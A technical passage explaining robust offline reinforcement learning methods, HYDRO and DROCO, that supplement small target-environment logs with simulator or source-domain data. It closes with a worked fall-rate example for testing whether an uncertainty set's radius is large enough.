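Sometimes the log comes from the environment the engineers care about but is too small. Le Pham Van and colleagues show that an existing robust offline method loses much of its robustness on Half-Cheetah as the log shrinks. Their method, HYDRO, adds data from an imperfect simulator that the learner can run freely, but keeps the uncertainty set centred on the environment that produced the log.

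Merging the two data sets would move that centre. If the log has 5 falls in 100 fast steps and the simulator adds 1,500 falls in 10,000, the estimated fall rate rises from 5% to 14.9%. With a total variation radius of 0.10, the learner would then guard against a fall rate of about 25%, instead of 15% with the log alone.

HYDRO instead estimates how far the simulator is from the worst-case model in the set, discards simulator records for which that estimate is unreliable, and samples the most relevant remaining records more often. In this example, a simulator with a 15% fall rate matches the worst case exactly, although methods that compare it with the log would rate it a poor match. Le Pham Van and colleagues report better results than existing methods on a range of tasks. However, the learner has to estimate the worst-case model from the same small log that HYDRO is meant to supplement.

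*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) presents DROCO, a method that works from fixed logs alone. It combines a small log from the target environment with more data from source environments whose dynamics differ. Earlier methods for this setting tried to keep these differences from spoiling the training. Qiao and colleagues first show that the policies these methods produce are fragile if the target environment changes after training, especially when target data are scarce.

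Their robust cross-domain Bellman operator is meant to handle both problems in one update, by guarding against changes at deployment and staying conservative about source transitions that don't fit the target's dynamics. Because this update can overestimate or underestimate values, DROCO adds a value penalty and fits the Q function with a Huber loss, which grows like the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss, compared with 50 under half the squared error, so a few badly mismatched source records have less influence on the fit. Qiao and colleagues report that DROCO outperforms strong baselines under various shifts and is more robust to changes in the dynamics.

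Engineers can also use records from the real environment to test whether the uncertainty set is large enough. Suppose they let the real robot take 200 fast steps, setting it upright after each fall, and it falls on 30 of them. The 95% interval for its fall rate is then about 10% to 20%. If the slow fall rate is at most 2%, moving slowly is better whenever the fast rate exceeds 7.6%, so these 200 steps are enough to choose moving slowly. The interval also extends above 15%, the highest fall rate that a radius of 0.10 allows, so that radius may be too small. The drawback of this test is that a real robot falls 30 times. With several thousand such records for each action, the engineers could centre the set on the real robot's frequencies, and the shrinking radius that Iyengar proposed for sampling error would then be appropriate.
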